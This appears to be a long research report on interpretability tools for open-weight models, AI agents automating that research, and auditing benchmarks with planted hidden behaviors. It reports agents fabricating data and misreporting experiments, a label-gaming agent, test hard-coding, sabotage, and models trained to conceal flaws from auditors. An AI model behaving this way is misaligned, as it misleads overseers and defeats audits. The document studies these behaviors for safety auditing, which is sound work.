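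The outsider could not search the training data. The closest substitute would be to fine-tune a similar model on English prompts with untranslated replies, then check whether it starts switching languages and whether its activations represent the foreign language as early as the original model's do. A positive result would show that such data can cause the behavior, but other faults in the data might cause it too, and only the developer could check which faults the original data contained.

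## How much expertise does the work take, and can AI agents supply it?

Developers have specialists as well as training data. *Llama Scope* has 12 authors, Goodfire's report on its R1 SAEs has nine, and *Gemma Scope 2* has six. These numbers are only a rough guide to how many people the work takes, because author lists leave out the people who run the computers. DeepMind's six authors could hardly have stored all their activations without Google's data centers.

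Building a tool for a very large model takes four main skills: running the model across many GPUs while recording activations, tuning the training run, recognizing patterns typical of the model family (such as R1's stock opening), and designing tests that could prove a feature's label wrong. Public software has made running models and training tools much easier, and AI agents can write much of the remaining code, but noticing that a result is wrong still takes an expert's time.

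### Running the model

Goodfire's account of modifying an inference server for Kimi K2 Thinking has three authors. An outsider can now start from public code. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute released *vLLM-Lens*, a plug-in for vLLM that records and steers the residual stream and tracks which activation belongs to which request. Its developers tested three lie-detection probes on Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, using 371 role-play examples. The test took four and a half minutes on 16 H100 GPUs, while the same test on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took two minutes on two GPUs. In a separate test on one GPU, recording activations made vLLM only about 20% slower. *vLLM Hook v0* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar plug-in from IBM.

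*vLLM-Lens* covers only the residual stream, so anyone who wants to read neurons or attention heads has to extend it. The developers found that coding agents can add such code fairly easily but struggle to reason about vLLM's internal workings. This is risky because code that assigns activations to the wrong tokens still runs, and its output still looks like activations.

Researchers without a large server can use the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared service with free access keys. They use its Python package, *NNsight*, to specify which activations to read or change. NDIF then runs these instructions on a model it has already loaded and returns the results. It splits its largest models, such as Llama 3.1 405B, across many GPUs. NDIF also hosts "DeepSeek-R1 models", but that name can also refer to the distilled models, so anyone hoping to use Goodfire's R1 SAEs there would need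 to check that the full R1 is available.

Neuronpedia's *Fall Update* announced similar access to Llama 3.3 70B with Goodfire's SAE. A user sends a prompt and gets back the features it activates most. For a very new model or a company's own fine-tuned copy, an outsider will probably still have to rent a server.

### Training runs and silent mistakes

Public packages have reduced much of SAE training to filling in settings. SAELens is widely used. Another package, *Llamascopium*, comes from OpenMOSS, which also produced *Llama Scope*. *Llamascopium* can spread training over many GPUs and convert the results to SAELens's format. Its documentation includes a single settings file that defines a complete training run for the tiny Pythia-160M.

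Even that example contains a slip, since the text describes training an SAE on layer 5 but the settings select layer 6. The settings also start and end with 50 active features per token, so the gradual reduction in active features that He and colleagues relied on appears to do nothing. Neither problem matters much in a demonstration, but a newcomer who copied the file for a larger model would get no error message about either.

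For Gemma 3, most people don't need to train anything. Google DeepMind explains how to load an SAE from *Gemma Scope 2* in a few lines of code, and generally recommends 64K or 256K features with 30 to 60 active per token. The first group to train an SAE for a new trillion-parameter model has no such advice, and if it picks the wrong layer, it has to record the activations again.

An agent also has to learn the model's quirks. Some are simple once somebody has written them down. For example, ceselder warns in *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)* that the model's chat formatting opens a reasoning section unless the user switches it off, and an agent can read that warning as easily as a person can. Others take investigation to find, such as the large activations that Goodfire found several words into R1's replies.

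The J-lens has fewer settings to get wrong. In *Jacobian Lens*, Neuronpedia offers ready-made lenses for 36 models, the largest of which is Llama 70B, and asks for contributions for bigger ones. *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* covers Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines with about 950 billion parameters. The fit took 18.6 hours on two servers with eight H200s each, or about 300 GPU-hours, which would cost about $900 at $3 per GPU-hour. Lenses fitted separately on each half of the text agreed almost perfectly, so 250 short passages were enough for a stable average. But all the passages came from Wikipedia, so the lens may work less well on chats.

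Close agreement can also hide a mistake. During the work on *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a mix-up of one layer still gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 to a published lens, so the remaining difference looked like noise instead of a bug.

### An agent extends the J-lens

In *J-space, open models*, Elie had an AI agent do nearly all the work. Anthropic had reported that the middle layers of its own models contain directions that steer what a model writes, and Elie wanted to know whether and how this carried over to open models. Elie discussed ideas with Anthropic's Claude Fable and let it run experiments on a cluster almost autonomously.

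Elie calls everything on the page except one personal message "vibe coded", meaning an AI did the work with little human review, and adds "i'm not an expert in this domain". The author is apparently Elie Bakouch, a research engineer who spoke about automating AI research in *the era of (auto) research* (2026), so "not an expert" here doesn't mean a beginner.

The six experiments asked how far ahead in a text a change to an activation has effects, when the structure forms during training, whether it transfers between models, how it grows with model size, how much it depends on the text, and what happens in mixture-of-experts models. All of them start from the J-lens direction that promotes each of 4,096 common tokens. Related tokens have similar directions, so the project estimated how many independent directions a layer uses with the participation ratio,

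$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the amount of variation along direction $i$. Two directions with equal variation give a ratio of 2, while variations of 3 and 1 give $16/10 = 1.6$. In the middle layers, the 4,096 token directions had a ratio of 200 to 600.

Different models use different coordinates, so comparing their directions number by number doesn't work. The project instead tabulated how strongly each token's direction overlaps with every other token's, then took the cosine between two models' tables. Two fits of the same model scored about 0.997, and two different models at the same relative depth scored roughly 0.5 to 0.7.

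One early result was partly an artifact. In texts of 128 tokens, changing an activation in a middle layer had an effect 96 tokens later that was 56% as large as the effect 12 tokens later, which seemed to fit the idea that middle layers "hold things in mind". But only about the first 30 tokens of such a text have another token 96 places ahead of them, so the long-distance figures came entirely from the beginnings of texts. With texts of 4,096 tokens, the figure for one Qwen model fell to 26%, and the effect kept fading. The finding that the effect dropped by a factor of about 2.3 at the later edge of the middle layers, whatever the distance, held up.

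Encouragingly, the project caught this. According to the page, every number was recalculated from the saved results, but the original 56% would have passed that check because the flaw was in the experiment's design. Elie says the design probably wouldn't make complete sense to an expert, and that the experiments would never have happened without the agent. The results are best treated as leads for an expert to follow up.

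### NLAs on a small budget

Individuals have also rebuilt natural language autoencoders with help from the public code. AlexWortega's *Qwen3-1.7B Natural Language Autoencoder* describes a version that took about two days of vibe coding and ran on an old V100 GPU. DeepSeek V3 wrote the warm-start summaries for about $22.

Reinforcement learning with the standard reward then raised the share of variance explained from 0.35 to 0.40, but the descriptions began to follow a fixed template. AlexWortega made half of the reward depend on whether a description matched its own activation better than it matched others in the batch. The page lists the two resulting NLAs as free of the problem.

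The published samples suggest otherwise. All 20 from one of these NLAs begin "Syntactic feature: The last token" and then quote the token. The prompts were about subjects such as Tiananmen Square and Tibet, but the descriptions are mostly about grammar, and one calls "the" an indefinite article. The page also compares the NLA's score with that of an NLA for a larger Qwen model, although ceselder points out that such scores aren't comparable across models. It also credits the original NLA paper, whose first author is Fraser-Taliente, to "Lin et al." The score doesn't reflect any of these problems, but an expert reader could spot each of them in minutes.

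*TinyNLA* ran on a laptop GPU with 4 GB of memory. On a scale where 0% is a blind guess and 100% is a perfect reconstruction, its descriptions scored 16% for GPT-2 and 43% for Qwen2.5-0.5B. The developer noticed that the Qwen descriptions almost always quoted the current word. A plain summary of the text plus a sentence naming that word, written without access to the activation, scored 36% to 38%, so the NLA's real advantage was only about five points.

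The Qwen version did better at naming concepts, such as weddings, that the developer had added to the activations. It named 81% of the concepts added at medium strength, compared with 7% to 12% when the added vector was random.

At a larger scale, ceselder trained an NLA for Qwen3.6-27B on six B200 GPUs during a project for MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. The reconstruction score rose from 53% to around 78% over 800 steps of 440 seconds each, or almost 590 GPU-hours. Anthropic used about as many for Gemma-3-27B, though on older GPUs. ceselder saved checkpoints during training and writes "I don't know what checkpoint is most useful, my guess is 300." The reconstruction score can't show which one is most useful, as Bazzani and Mossing's results showed.

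Reusing these models also takes some care. ceselder's *nanoNLA* adds the activation to a token's existing vector, while the original method replaces that vector with the activation. A user who loads a *nanoNLA* model with the original method would give it a kind of input it wasn't trained on.

### Can agents check their own conclusions?

Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* (2025) reports on several months of using agents for interpretability research. In an early trial, Goodfire asked an agent to find interesting SAE features in Evo 2, a model of DNA. The features the agent found included one for ribosomal RNA that Goodfire's researchers had already described in a paper.

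The agents were also too optimistic. When one couldn't get a dataset, it might invent the data and plot the expected trend. Agents described an F1 score of 0.5, where 1 is perfect, as "meaningful signal", and accepted 100% accuracy that came from a bug. A second model can catch some of these mistakes, as when GPT-5 found an error in experiment code that Claude Sonnet 4 had written. Goodfire suggests also running several agents on one question and treating agreement as replication, but copies of the same model are likely to miss the same errors. Goodfire concluded that human checking was the main bottleneck.

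Agents have improved a lot since then. Prime Intellect tested whether agents could train a small language model in fewer steps, and Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than other models. The models differed in which experiments they chose and how they interpreted noisy results. None invented a fundamentally new method. However, that task has a clear score, and interpreting a feature usually doesn't.

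In *Automating Interpretability with Agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne gave an agent an imperfect score to aim at. The agent labeled SAE features for Gemma 2 2B, and could steer the model or write sentences meant to disprove its current label. They compared its labels with those from human interpretability researchers and from Delphi, EleutherAI's software that writes a label in one pass. On the detection test, Delphi scored 85%, the agent 81% and the humans 58%.

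The humans probably weren't worse at understanding the features. Their labels covered weak activations and edge cases, which seems to have confused the model that graded them. For one feature, Delphi's label, "so far", scored 97.5%, while a human label that also included "thus far" and "to date" scored 59%. The agent learned little from its extra freedom. In one run it reworded a label 45 times to gain two points, without running another experiment. About 15% of the features needed a description of their effect on the output, but the agent rarely used steering because the score didn't reward such descriptions.

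The agent cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, or about $6,000 to $28,000 for a dictionary of 16K features, which is a lot for labels that score no better. However, *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) reports that agents that test competing hypotheses improve on one-pass labels, so the agent's design may matter.

Another option is to compare an agent's conclusions with published research, but Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found problems with this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. They gave Claude Opus 4.1 the attention heads and other parts that earlier researchers had tied to six tasks, and had it work out what each part does. In one task, GPT-2 has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The agent made about 14 tool calls per part, yet its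 answers matched the published ones about as well as those Claude wrote in one pass from a fixed set of results.

Claude could also list the heads for the Mary and John task and their functions from memory, but it never mentioned this during the analysis. To test whether Claude was using the experimental results, the researchers mixed them with shuffled ones. Accuracy fell sharply when more than 70% of the mixture was shuffled, so Claude can't have relied on memory alone. Some of the published answers were also doubtful. Earlier researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but the head attended most to that token in only 42% of 150 new examples.

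Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published answer. They swap the weights of two attention heads and measure how much the model's predictions change, since heads that do the same job should be interchangeable. If $a$ is a head's average distance from the others in its group and $b$ is its average distance from the nearest other group, its score is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

Across five tasks, human experts' groupings averaged between 0.02 and 0.21, the agent's between −0.13 and 0.07, and random ones between −0.28 and −0.18. The test can help choose the best of several runs, but it can't check the labels, because heads that belong together can still share a wrong description.

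Another approach is to have agents review the research. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, describes a system that reruns experiments and checks whether the findings extend to new cases. It also warns of agents that claim to have done ablation studies, which remove part of a model to see what changes, when their code shows they didn't. The speaker thinks automation won't advance interpretability without automated evaluation, but that nobody yet has the tools to evaluate the evaluators. Until those tools exist, an outsider who relies on an agent needs a person to confirm that the agent ran the experiments it reported and to test the most mundane alternative explanation, as the developer of *TinyNLA* did with the current word.

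## Do these tools uncover behaviors that experimenters have hidden?

Researchers test which tools help an investigator by training a model to have a particular flaw and asking the investigator to find it. They call such a model a model organism. The Haiku model that puts chocolate in omelettes is one, but a single model can't show which tools work in general. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 model organisms for *AuditBench*. They also tested Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, so their results show how much a tool that outsiders built from the weights helps an investigator.

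### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviors

All the models in the main experiments are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, and each has one of 14 behaviors. Some behaviors, such as flattering the user, show up in almost any conversation. Others appear only in particular situations, such as quietly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. In a behavior similar to deleting failed tests, the model responds to an impossible coding problem by hard-coding the answers to the test cases and presenting the result as a complete solution.

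Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each behavior in two ways. They trained some versions of Llama on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behavior. These descriptions were enough to produce the behavior once a system prompt told the model that it was PRISM-4.

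Many of the models then readily admitted the behavior when asked, which would make the game too easy. The researchers therefore had an automated attacker extract confessions and another model rewrite the replies to leave the confessions out. The weaker training against confession taught the model to imitate the rewritten replies. The stronger training, which used a method called KTO, also included the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. Combining 14 behaviors, two ways of implanting them and two kinds of training against confession gives 56 models.

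Training a model to have one flaw can accidentally give it another. In the first version of the benchmark, about 11% of the training pairs for the stronger method had a user's message where the assistant's reply should have been. Models trained on these pairs sometimes finished a reply and then made up the user's answer to it. The researchers found this behavior in a fifth of the transcripts they sampled, so they corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment. The results below come from the retrained models.

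The benchmark also includes versions of a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, some of which barely show the behaviors they are supposed to hide. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) set a standard in advance for 13 of them. Each had to show its behavior on more than half of the relevant prompts, and clearly more often than ordinary Qwen. Only seven passed, so when an investigator fails on one of the other six, the reason may be the model's weak behavior rather than the tool.

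### Chatting, automated prompts and white-box tools

The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target model, and in most setups it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten behaviors that the target might be hiding. A run succeeded if another model judged that at least one of the ten was right. Each setup had 896 runs, 16 on each target.

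Allowing ten guesses is generous, since nine can be wrong without penalty. The agent also knew that there was a hidden behavior to find. An outsider usually wouldn't know this, and would have to work out which of the ten suspicions to believe.

| Added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with automated prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with automated prompts | 53.2% |
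| Prefilling, with automated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without automation | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. In text completion, the target continues a piece of raw text with no chat formatting. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. In prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the reply and the target continues from there. Many chat services don't allow these methods, but anyone who runs a model from its weights can use them easily. The tools helped only when a second model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time for the agent.

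Text completion did best largely because of how the researchers made the targets. On models trained on documents, it succeeded in 86.6% of runs after the weaker training against confession and 82.6% after the stronger. Its overall average was 58.0%, which implies a success rate of only about 31% on models trained on demonstrations. A model trained on thousands of reports about PRISM-4 tends to produce more such reports when it continues raw text. Real flaws seldom come with documents that describe them, so 58.0% probably overestimates how often text completion would uncover such flaws.

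There were five white-box tools: Goodfire's SAE, the logit lens, an activation oracle and two kinds of steering. For the SAE, Sheshadri and colleagues ran each target on 50 fixed prompts and recorded its activations at layer 50. They took the 50 strongest features at each token, used Claude to discard grammatical features and tokens whose features had no common theme, and gave the agent Goodfire's descriptions of what remained. The SAE brought little benefit on any type of target, and neither did the logit lens. As a group, the white-box tools helped on only one type:

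| How the behavior was implanted | Training against confession | Average effect of the white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Demonstrations | Weaker | About 34% with or without them |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points worse than chat alone |
| Demonstrations | Stronger | 3.8 points worse than chat alone |

These effects almost cancel out, but honesty steering lowers the average considerably. Excluding it, the other four tools averaged about three points better than chat alone. The activation oracle and a kind of steering based on prefilled confessions were the strongest, and each beat chat alone on eight of the 14 behaviors.

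The SAE did help in one case. A model trained on documents was skeptical of AI regulation whenever specific legislation came up. The agent noticed this in one of 16 runs with chat alone. The SAE raised that to eight, because features for AI governance and for criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI laws. However, the agent succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle and in 15 with automated prefilling. The researchers had also tuned their tools, including the filter for SAE features, on 12 targets that included this one, so the result is weak evidence of how well the SAE would work on a new model.

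### Why good evidence doesn't always help

Some tools produced outputs that clearly pointed to the hidden behavior but didn't help the agent find it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three explanations.

The agent often barely used the tool. In two thirds of the runs where it had the manual version of text completion, the agent never tried it. With this version, it found only about 15% of the document-trained behaviors that the automated version reliably brought out. When the agent could prefill a reply, it often chose words that the target would probably have written anyway.

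Other tools sent the agent after false leads. Targets steered toward honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated those instead of asking its own questions. On the document-trained models with weaker training against confession, the agent scored 11 points lower with this steering than with chat alone. Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program that had already tested each target in hundreds of conversations, had a similar effect. Agents that read them questioned the target only about a third as often as agents without them.

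The agent also had trouble turning clues into hypotheses. For the model that hard-codes test cases, the SAE showed a feature described as "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". This is an excellent clue to someone who knows the answer, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never checked whether the model's solutions worked on new inputs.

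Better instructions or a more capable agent should reduce neglect and distraction. Vague clues are a harder problem, because a feature for programming formats would also be active in a model that does nothing wrong. How accurately a tool produces relevant evidence is therefore a poor measure of how useful it is to someone who doesn't know the answer.

### Models with a secret word

A more limited test hides a single word. "Taboo" models learn to give hints about a secret word without saying it. They are convenient for checking whether an NLA built for one model also works on a fine-tuned copy, which matters to anyone who can't train a new NLA for every copy.

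*Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested the published NLAs for four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each NLA was applied, unchanged, to three copies of its model, each hiding a different word: "moon", "ship" or "snow". Across the 12 copies, the NLAs' descriptions named the hidden word at 14% to 27% of token positions.

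The prompts never contained the secret words, so the NLA could not have copied them from there. The researchers also compared the NLA's descriptions of the same text in different copies. A copy's own secret word appeared at 12% to 25% of positions, while another copy's word appeared at 2.8% at most. This is a convincing control because only the activations differed.

An auditor doesn't have to describe every token. Torrielli and colleagues kept 95.8% of the success rate on three of four datasets while describing only 5% of tokens, which they chose with a simple classifier based on each token's place in the conversation. The datasets also covered lying and attempts to hijack a model's instructions.

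Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave the NLA the difference between two models instead. For the same text $x$ and position $p$, they computed

$$\Delta_p(x) = h_p^{\text{altered}}(x) - h_p^{\text{original}}(x).$$

Much of what both models represent about the text cancels out, which leaves mainly the effect of the fine-tuning. The test covered 20 taboo models for each of the four originals, using prompts unrelated to the game. For most taboo models, the descriptions named the right word far more often than descriptions of the other taboo models named that same word. The exceptions were "book" and, to a lesser extent, "song", which the NLA mentioned for nearly every taboo model.

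The word was easiest to read at the tokens before the user's prompt, so an investigator could find it without guessing what to ask. That would be a great advantage if it also held for more complicated behaviors.

NLAs normally learn to describe whole activations, so differences between activations are unlike anything in their training data. Blasi Núñez and colleagues trained an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B further on differences, using six taboo models whose secret words they knew and rewarding descriptions that named the word. On seven other taboo models, the share of descriptions with the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%, while wrong secret words mostly stayed below 2%. For Gemma-3-12B, the share with the right word rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%. An outsider who can fine-tune the model they are studying could also make taboo models for this training.

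The NLAs worked better on some copies than on others. On prompts about the game, the NLA for Llama 3.3 70B rebuilt the altered copies' activations much less accurately than the original's, with the share of variance explained falling by 0.24 to 0.39. The Qwen NLA was useless on Qwen2.5-Coder, a version that Alibaba had trained on another 5.5 trillion tokens. A heavily retrained model probably needs its own NLA.

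A secret word is also about as easy a target as one could design, because it is one common word that matters throughout the conversation. A tendency to cheat on tests, by contrast, may appear only under certain conditions, and no single word identifies it.

### The traces of narrow training

Comparing an altered model with its original can work almost too well for uncovering hidden behaviors. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran each one and its original on 10,000 random web texts and, for each of the first five tokens, averaged the difference between the two models' activations across the texts. They checked which words these average differences promoted, and also added the differences to the altered model's activations while the model generated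 text.

The differences revealed the planted behaviors even though the web texts were unrelated to them. When a model that had learned false facts about baking was steered and asked for a joke, it wrote something like a cake recipe. A GPT-5 agent that had these results and could ask five questions identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. The best agent without these results identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions.

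Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time. Removing the shift made predictions worse on the fine-tuning text and, for two of three models, better on ordinary text. Broad training of the kind that turns a base model into a chatbot left little or no trace, so a real flaw that emerged from such training might be much harder to detect.

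This simple method even beat the NLAs on a broader kind of flaw. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested both on three Qwen models that had become generally misaligned after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice. On a scale from 1 to 5, an agent using the average differences scored 3.55, one with an activation oracle 3.18, one with the NLA 2.67 and one that could only ask questions 1.80. The NLA's descriptions repeatedly opened with the genre of the text, such as a blog article. The agent mistook this label for the main finding and often missed the bad advice.

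Minder and colleagues recommend mixing unrelated text into the training of model organisms, which removed most of the traces in their tests. But Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, found that mixing doesn't reliably make a behavior harder to detect. They trained 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods. They tuned the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data clearly lowered the success of activation oracles in two of eight comparisons, clearly raised it in two and made little difference in the other four.

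Other changes had a larger effect. The most realistic training method added the quirk to the data of an ordinary training stage, where it made up less than 2.5% of the examples. The resulting models were usually among the hardest to read. The researchers also trained a second model, from a different model family, on text written by the first. Activation oracles then succeeded 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% for models trained directly. So a tool's score for the same behavior depends a great deal on how the experimenters planted it.

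The best results in that study also generally required a reference model for comparison, which outsiders don't always have. Even if they subtract DeepSeek-V3's base model from R1, the difference will include everything, good and bad, that DeepSeek taught R1 after the first stage of training.

Unrealistic training may also make the game harder. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, point out that narrow training can damage a model's general abilities. They retested 19 models with the quirks from *The Model Organism Lottery* and found that the logit lens worked better on models that had kept more general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Some tools may therefore look worse in these games than they would on an undamaged model.

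### A borrowed SAE and a small investigator

AuditBench may also be somewhat unfair to SAEs. Goodfire trained its SAE on ordinary Llama, without the implanted behaviors, so the SAE may have no feature for what the extra training added. An outsider studying a real flaw would normally train the SAE on the flawed model.

Szablewski and colleagues tried an SAE from *Gemma Scope 2* on 12 altered copies of the model it was made for. On general prompts, only one copy had more active features related to its quirk than noise could explain, and only barely. But on prompts about military subjects, all five copies that tended to bring up submarines passed this test. An SAE for the parent model can therefore detect a planted behavior, but this helps mainly after the investigator has found the right subject. The researchers used one layer of a very small model and a dictionary of only 16,000 features,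 so a larger SAE might do better.

A new SAE for each altered model might not be enough either, since agents using the one made for the flawed Haiku model reported no feature for the general cause of that model's behavior.

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) found no reliable benefit from SAEs even with GPT-5.1, which is considerably stronger than Claude Haiku 4.5. This is evidence against another possible explanation for the SAE's poor result, that Haiku was too weak to use it. The researchers trained 720 copies of a small Gemma model to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. For example, a copy might decide whether to buy a car based on one to four of ten listed facts. GPT-5.1 saw ten of the copy's decisions and the output of one tool, and had to work out the rule. A second model then used GPT-5.1's version of the rule to predict new decisions.

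Asking for an explanation worked at least as well as any white-box tool for copies that had learned to explain their decisions truthfully. When copies gave no explanation or a false one, gradient-based tools, which estimate how much each fact affects the answer, raised accuracy by three to five percentage points. SAEs, the logit lens and circuit tracing didn't reliably help.

This weakens the excuse but doesn't rule it out, because the tasks differ. GPT-5.1 had to find an exact rule from a fixed set of results and couldn't ask the model anything further, while an investigator on AuditBench only needs to recognize a general habit and can test its suspicions in conversation. Rerunning the benchmark with one of today's best models as the investigator would be a more direct test.

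A better tool can also make up for a weak investigator. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports beating every earlier method with the benchmark's standard agent. An introspection adapter is a small set of added weights, trained to make fine-tuned models report the behaviors they have learned. The agent gets a direct statement about the behavior, so it has less to infer from scattered clues. But the adapter learned from models with planted behaviors, so it may depend on something those models share.

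### What the known answers make possible

Despite these problems, measuring how often the tools fail required models with known flaws. Knowing the flaws also shows which tools mislead. For example, honesty steering produces fluent confessions that look like excellent evidence, and someone studying a real model, whose flaws aren't known in advance, might well have believed them.

A good auditing game should include models with nothing to find. AuditBench has none in its main comparison, so it can't measure how often an agent would wrongly flag a harmless model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included some in its test of Anthropic's own auditing methods. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models that had learned to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. That is a good result,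 but the test covered only five models, and the saboteurs had not learned to hide.

It is uncertain how far these scores carry over to flaws that arose on their own, as *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also notes. Zhong and colleagues argue that failures are still informative, because a method that struggles with a simple planted rule is unlikely to succeed in a real audit. This is reasonable, although the damage that narrow training does to a model could sometimes cause a failure.

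Outsiders can use the same approach to test their own tools. They could plant several behaviors in copies of the model they study, using different training methods, and give a few other copies harmless extra training. Someone who doesn't know which copies are which could then use the tool to investigate them all. The hits and false alarms would roughly show how much to trust the tool on that model, at least for behaviors like the planted ones.

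## Do they explain misbehavior that nobody planted?

Nobody knows in advance what causes a flaw that arose on its own, but researchers can still test an explanation of it. If a model makes a mistake because of a particular word in the prompt, removing the word should make the mistake less common. *Would this change your answer?*, a study from August 2026, used such tests to find out whether SAEs, natural language autoencoders (NLAs) and activation oracles help explain the everyday mistakes of open-weight models.

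### Finding causes by editing prompts

The study's automated pipeline is called CHIVE, short for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits. It starts with thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations between people and chatbots, and has the target model answer each one 30 times. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and flags any unexpected behavior that appears in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question to test whether an answer shows the behavior.

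An Opus agent then looks for the cause, usually by trying 10 to 15 edits to the prompt. For each edit, it collects 30 new answers and has another model apply the same question to them. Finally, a judge model scores how well these experiments support the agent's explanation. One investigation costs about $1.90 in Opus fees, not counting the cost of running the target model.

In one case, a user had asked Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script that contained a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The function computes

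`Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min`

so `randomNum(10, 2)` picks a whole number from 0 to 9 and adds 2, which gives a result from 2 to 11. Gemma usually worked through these steps correctly and then stated the wrong range anyway, such as 2 to 9. It made this kind of error in 26 of 30 answers. After the agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, only 1 answer in 30 had the error. Other edits narrowed down the cause:

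| Edit to the prompt | Answers with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename both parameters `a` and `b` | 3% |
| Rename only `max` | 17% |
| Rename only `min` | 7% |
| Rename them `upper` and `lower` | 57% |
| Add a comment saying what each one does | 73% |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% |

So Gemma goes wrong mainly when both names suggest the ends of a range, and the rest of the script has little effect.

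Some of the other behaviors were closer to misconduct. One model invented a file name for a tool call because its system prompt told it to reply with "NO other text". Without that rule, it pointed out that the file was missing. Another helped an employee get around safety review and legal oversight, and the agent traced this to a line in the system prompt telling the model to be "direct, honest, and bold".

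Reading a model's written reasoning can't reliably replace these experiments. Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. But the show was also first on the list, and when the agent moved it to the end, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 answers.

CHIVE doesn't need access to activations, so a customer using a closed model could do the same thing, though more slowly. The explanations also cover only the prompt, not the computation that turns the names `max` and `min` into a mistake or what in Gemma's training is responsible. Tools that read activations should at least be able to help identify the computation.

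### Do the tools improve on reading the transcript?

To test this, the researchers turned CHIVE's experiments into claims, for example that renaming the parameters would change how often the error appears by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by 50 points or more and as false if it had changed the rate by 15 points or less, and they left out everything in between. The false claims were plausible, because they came from edits that the investigating agent had thought worth trying.

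A second agent, the predictor, read the transcript and the claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also call one of three tools up to five times. With the activation oracle, it asked a question about part of the transcript in each call. Each call to the NLA returned descriptions of up to 32 tokens, and each call to the SAE returned the 15 strongest features, with descriptions, at up to 32 tokens. An outsider could have used the same tools for Gemma, because all three are public.

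The table gives AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B (0.5 is chance).

| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool beat the transcript alone with any of the three predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The tools didn't help with Qwen3-8B either, whether or not it wrote out its reasoning. Varying the number of tool calls and tokens didn't help, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings.

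The predictor did use the tools' output, and sometimes it helped. In one case, Gemma had wrongly explained a piece of code, `*&a5`, as a trick to prevent compiler optimization. The NLA's descriptions repeated this idea and didn't mention the surrounding code. From this, the predictor correctly concluded that Gemma had memorized the association and would make the same mistake without the surrounding code.

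In another case, the NLA misled the predictor. Gemma had passed a tool the name of a Twitch streamer, "xqc", whom the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from a default value in a different tool's description. The predictor identified this source when it had only the transcript. When it also had the NLA's descriptions, which were about listing famous streamers, it wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

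The NLA's main weakness was that its descriptions rarely connected a cause with its effect. They usually covered both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behavior. But of the 479 claims where the edit changed the behavior, the descriptions that the predictor read stated the causal link for only 3 (0.6%). Checking the descriptions of every token in the transcripts raised this to just 1.2%. Vaguer hints were common, but they mostly repeated what was already in the transcript.

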